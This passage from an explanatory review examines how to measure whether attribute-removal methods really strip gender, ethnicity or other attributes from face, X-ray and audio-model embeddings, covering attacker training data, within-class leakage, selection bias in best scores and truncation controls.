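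New people can still be too different from those in the attacker's training data. To see what an attacker could do with training data closer to the test data than VGGFace2, Öztürk and colleagues split each test collection into two halves with no people in common, then trained the attacker on one half and tested it on the other. This corresponds to a thief who knows the attributes of some of the people enrolled in the stolen system.

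For a TEMPER model with 128 numbers and λ = 3, new attackers predicted ethnicity with 53.4% accuracy, up from 36.2% for the original attackers, even though they trained on only about 19,000 templates instead of 3.1 million. This also changes which method looks best. The model had the highest true match rate of any method that leaked at most 40% under the original attackers, but it now exceeds that limit. None of the TEMPER ethnicity models tested with new attackers stayed within the near-chance limit of 27.5%, although the best came close, at 28.7%.

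Attackers trained on similar data are not always stronger. On the nearly collapsed templates, they predicted gender with 55.5% accuracy, while the attacker with more data reached 70.4%. A tester should therefore train both kinds and keep the higher score.

### Leakage within a task class

An attack can do no better than chance overall but still succeed among people with the same task label, as in the coin-flip example from the first section. He and colleagues therefore recommend giving the attacker the true task label and measuring the AUC separately within each class. Averaging the AUCs over the classes can hide one in which the attack works well.

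The task label may itself reveal the attribute, and no change to the embedding can prevent that. If a proportion $\pi_1$ of people with the attribute have a positive label, and $\pi_0$ of those without it, someone who knows only the label can reach an AUC of

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{|\pi_1 - \pi_0|}{2}.$$

In the chest X-ray data, where these proportions are 88% and 11%, the diagnosis alone predicts the chest tube with an AUC of about 0.885. An attack can score below this figure even when the embeddings leak information about the tube beyond the diagnosis. After LEACE, for example, an attack on the X-ray embeddings scored below 0.885, but attackers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. A score above 0.885 does prove additional leakage.

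### Chance accuracy in an audio model

Asking a model about an attribute is a much weaker test of removal than training an attacker on its embeddings. Al Ali, Libovický and Lauscher (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods*, used gradient reversal to remove speakers' gender from the audio encoders of three language models. They then discarded the classifier used in training and asked each model for the speaker's gender in 970 recordings, balanced between men and women. The models could also answer that the gender was unclear.

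Accuracy for one model, Qwen3-Omni, fell from 99.9% to 54.5%, which is near chance, because it answered "female" 95.5% of the time. Al Ali and colleagues describe these answers as largely independent of the speaker's gender, but their percentages imply that the model could still detect it. Answering "female" every time would have given 50% accuracy. A "male" answer raises that figure if it is right and lowers it by the same amount if it is wrong. The model answered "male" for 4.5% of the recordings, so those answers could add 4.5 points only if practically all of them were right, whereas a model that couldn't detect gender would have got about half of them wrong.

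Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni scored 50.8%, but it declined to answer for 37.1% of the recordings, which counted as errors. When it answered, it was right 80.8% of the time. In a separate test where it described the speaker's voice, it used the correct pronoun in 72% of cases.

The way Al Ali and colleagues chose their models may have encouraged such results. They tried 48 combinations of settings for each model, saved four versions of each, and considered only versions that scored below 60% on this same gender test. That selects for any behaviour that lowers the score, including refusals and one-sided answers. A new classifier trained on the encoder's output would better test whether the encoder had lost the information, because it wouldn't depend on the language model's answers.

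### Reading the strongest score

Some attacker will usually beat chance by luck, so taking the highest of several scores biases the result upward. To measure this bias, Öztürk and colleagues randomly reassigned the attribute labels between people 1,000 times, keeping all photographs of a person under one label. Each time, they rescored the attackers' predictions and took the best score. For gender, 97.5% of these best scores were below a limit that varied by setting but was never higher than 51.4%.

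By this test, only four TEMPER settings were indistinguishable from chance. The setting behind the paper's main gender result was not among them, so its leakage of 52.2% is small but real. A score reliably below chance is also evidence of leakage, since anyone can reverse the predictions. *MANCE* (2026), which proposes a non-linear erasure method, therefore selects results by the absolute difference between their accuracy and the accuracy of always guessing the largest group.

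Leakage alone can't rank methods, because collapsed templates, like those of PFRNet and DVPF at their strongest settings, also have near-chance leakage. One solution is to limit the damage and compare leakage. *MANCE* lets accuracy on a second, wanted attribute fall by at most 1, 3, 5 or 10 percentage points and reports the lowest leakage within each limit. Öztürk and colleagues instead compare true match rates at equal leakage.

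### Controls that use no attribute labels

An embedding with fewer numbers usually reveals less about everything, including the attribute. A removal method that also shortens the embedding should therefore beat a plain reduction to fewer numbers. Öztürk and colleagues used two such controls, which keep either the leading principal components or a random selection of coordinates. Neither uses any information about gender. The table gives the highest true match rate each method achieved without exceeding a given gender leakage:

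| Method | Leakage at most 60% | Leakage at most 52.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Leading principal components | 82.3% | 5.1% |
| Random coordinates | 69.1% | 4.0% |
| DVPF (code version) | 32.7% | 8.2% |
| Multi-IVE | 68.8% | 15.7% |
| IVE | 79.3% | none |
| FaRM | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| PE-MIU | 87.9% | 64.7% |
| TEMPER | 94.2% | 82.4% |

(IVE deletes the coordinates that best predict the attribute, and Multi-IVE does the same with principal components.)

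At the looser limit of 70% gender leakage, plain truncation beats four of the six removal methods in the table. The table omits LEACE, INLP and PASS because they met neither that limit nor the stricter one of 60%.

A removal method should be compared with truncation at equal leakage rather than equal length. Truncation to 42 components leaks less than Multi-IVE with 128 (70.7% against 75.2%) and has a higher true match rate (92.0% against 90.2%). Comparing the two at 128 components hides this, because truncation to that length leaks 93.4%, which makes Multi-IVE's use of gender labels look very effective.

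To meet the stricter limit of gender leakage below 52.5%, however, truncation has to discard so much that it accepts only about one genuine pair in twenty, whereas TEMPER still accepts 82.4%. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that training against an attribute can achieve something that shortening the template alone can't. But most of the leakage reduction in that TEMPER model comes from its short template, which has only 22 numbers. Truncation to 22 components lowers leakage from 96.0% to 58.4%, and adversarial training lowers it only a further 6.2 points, to 52.2%.
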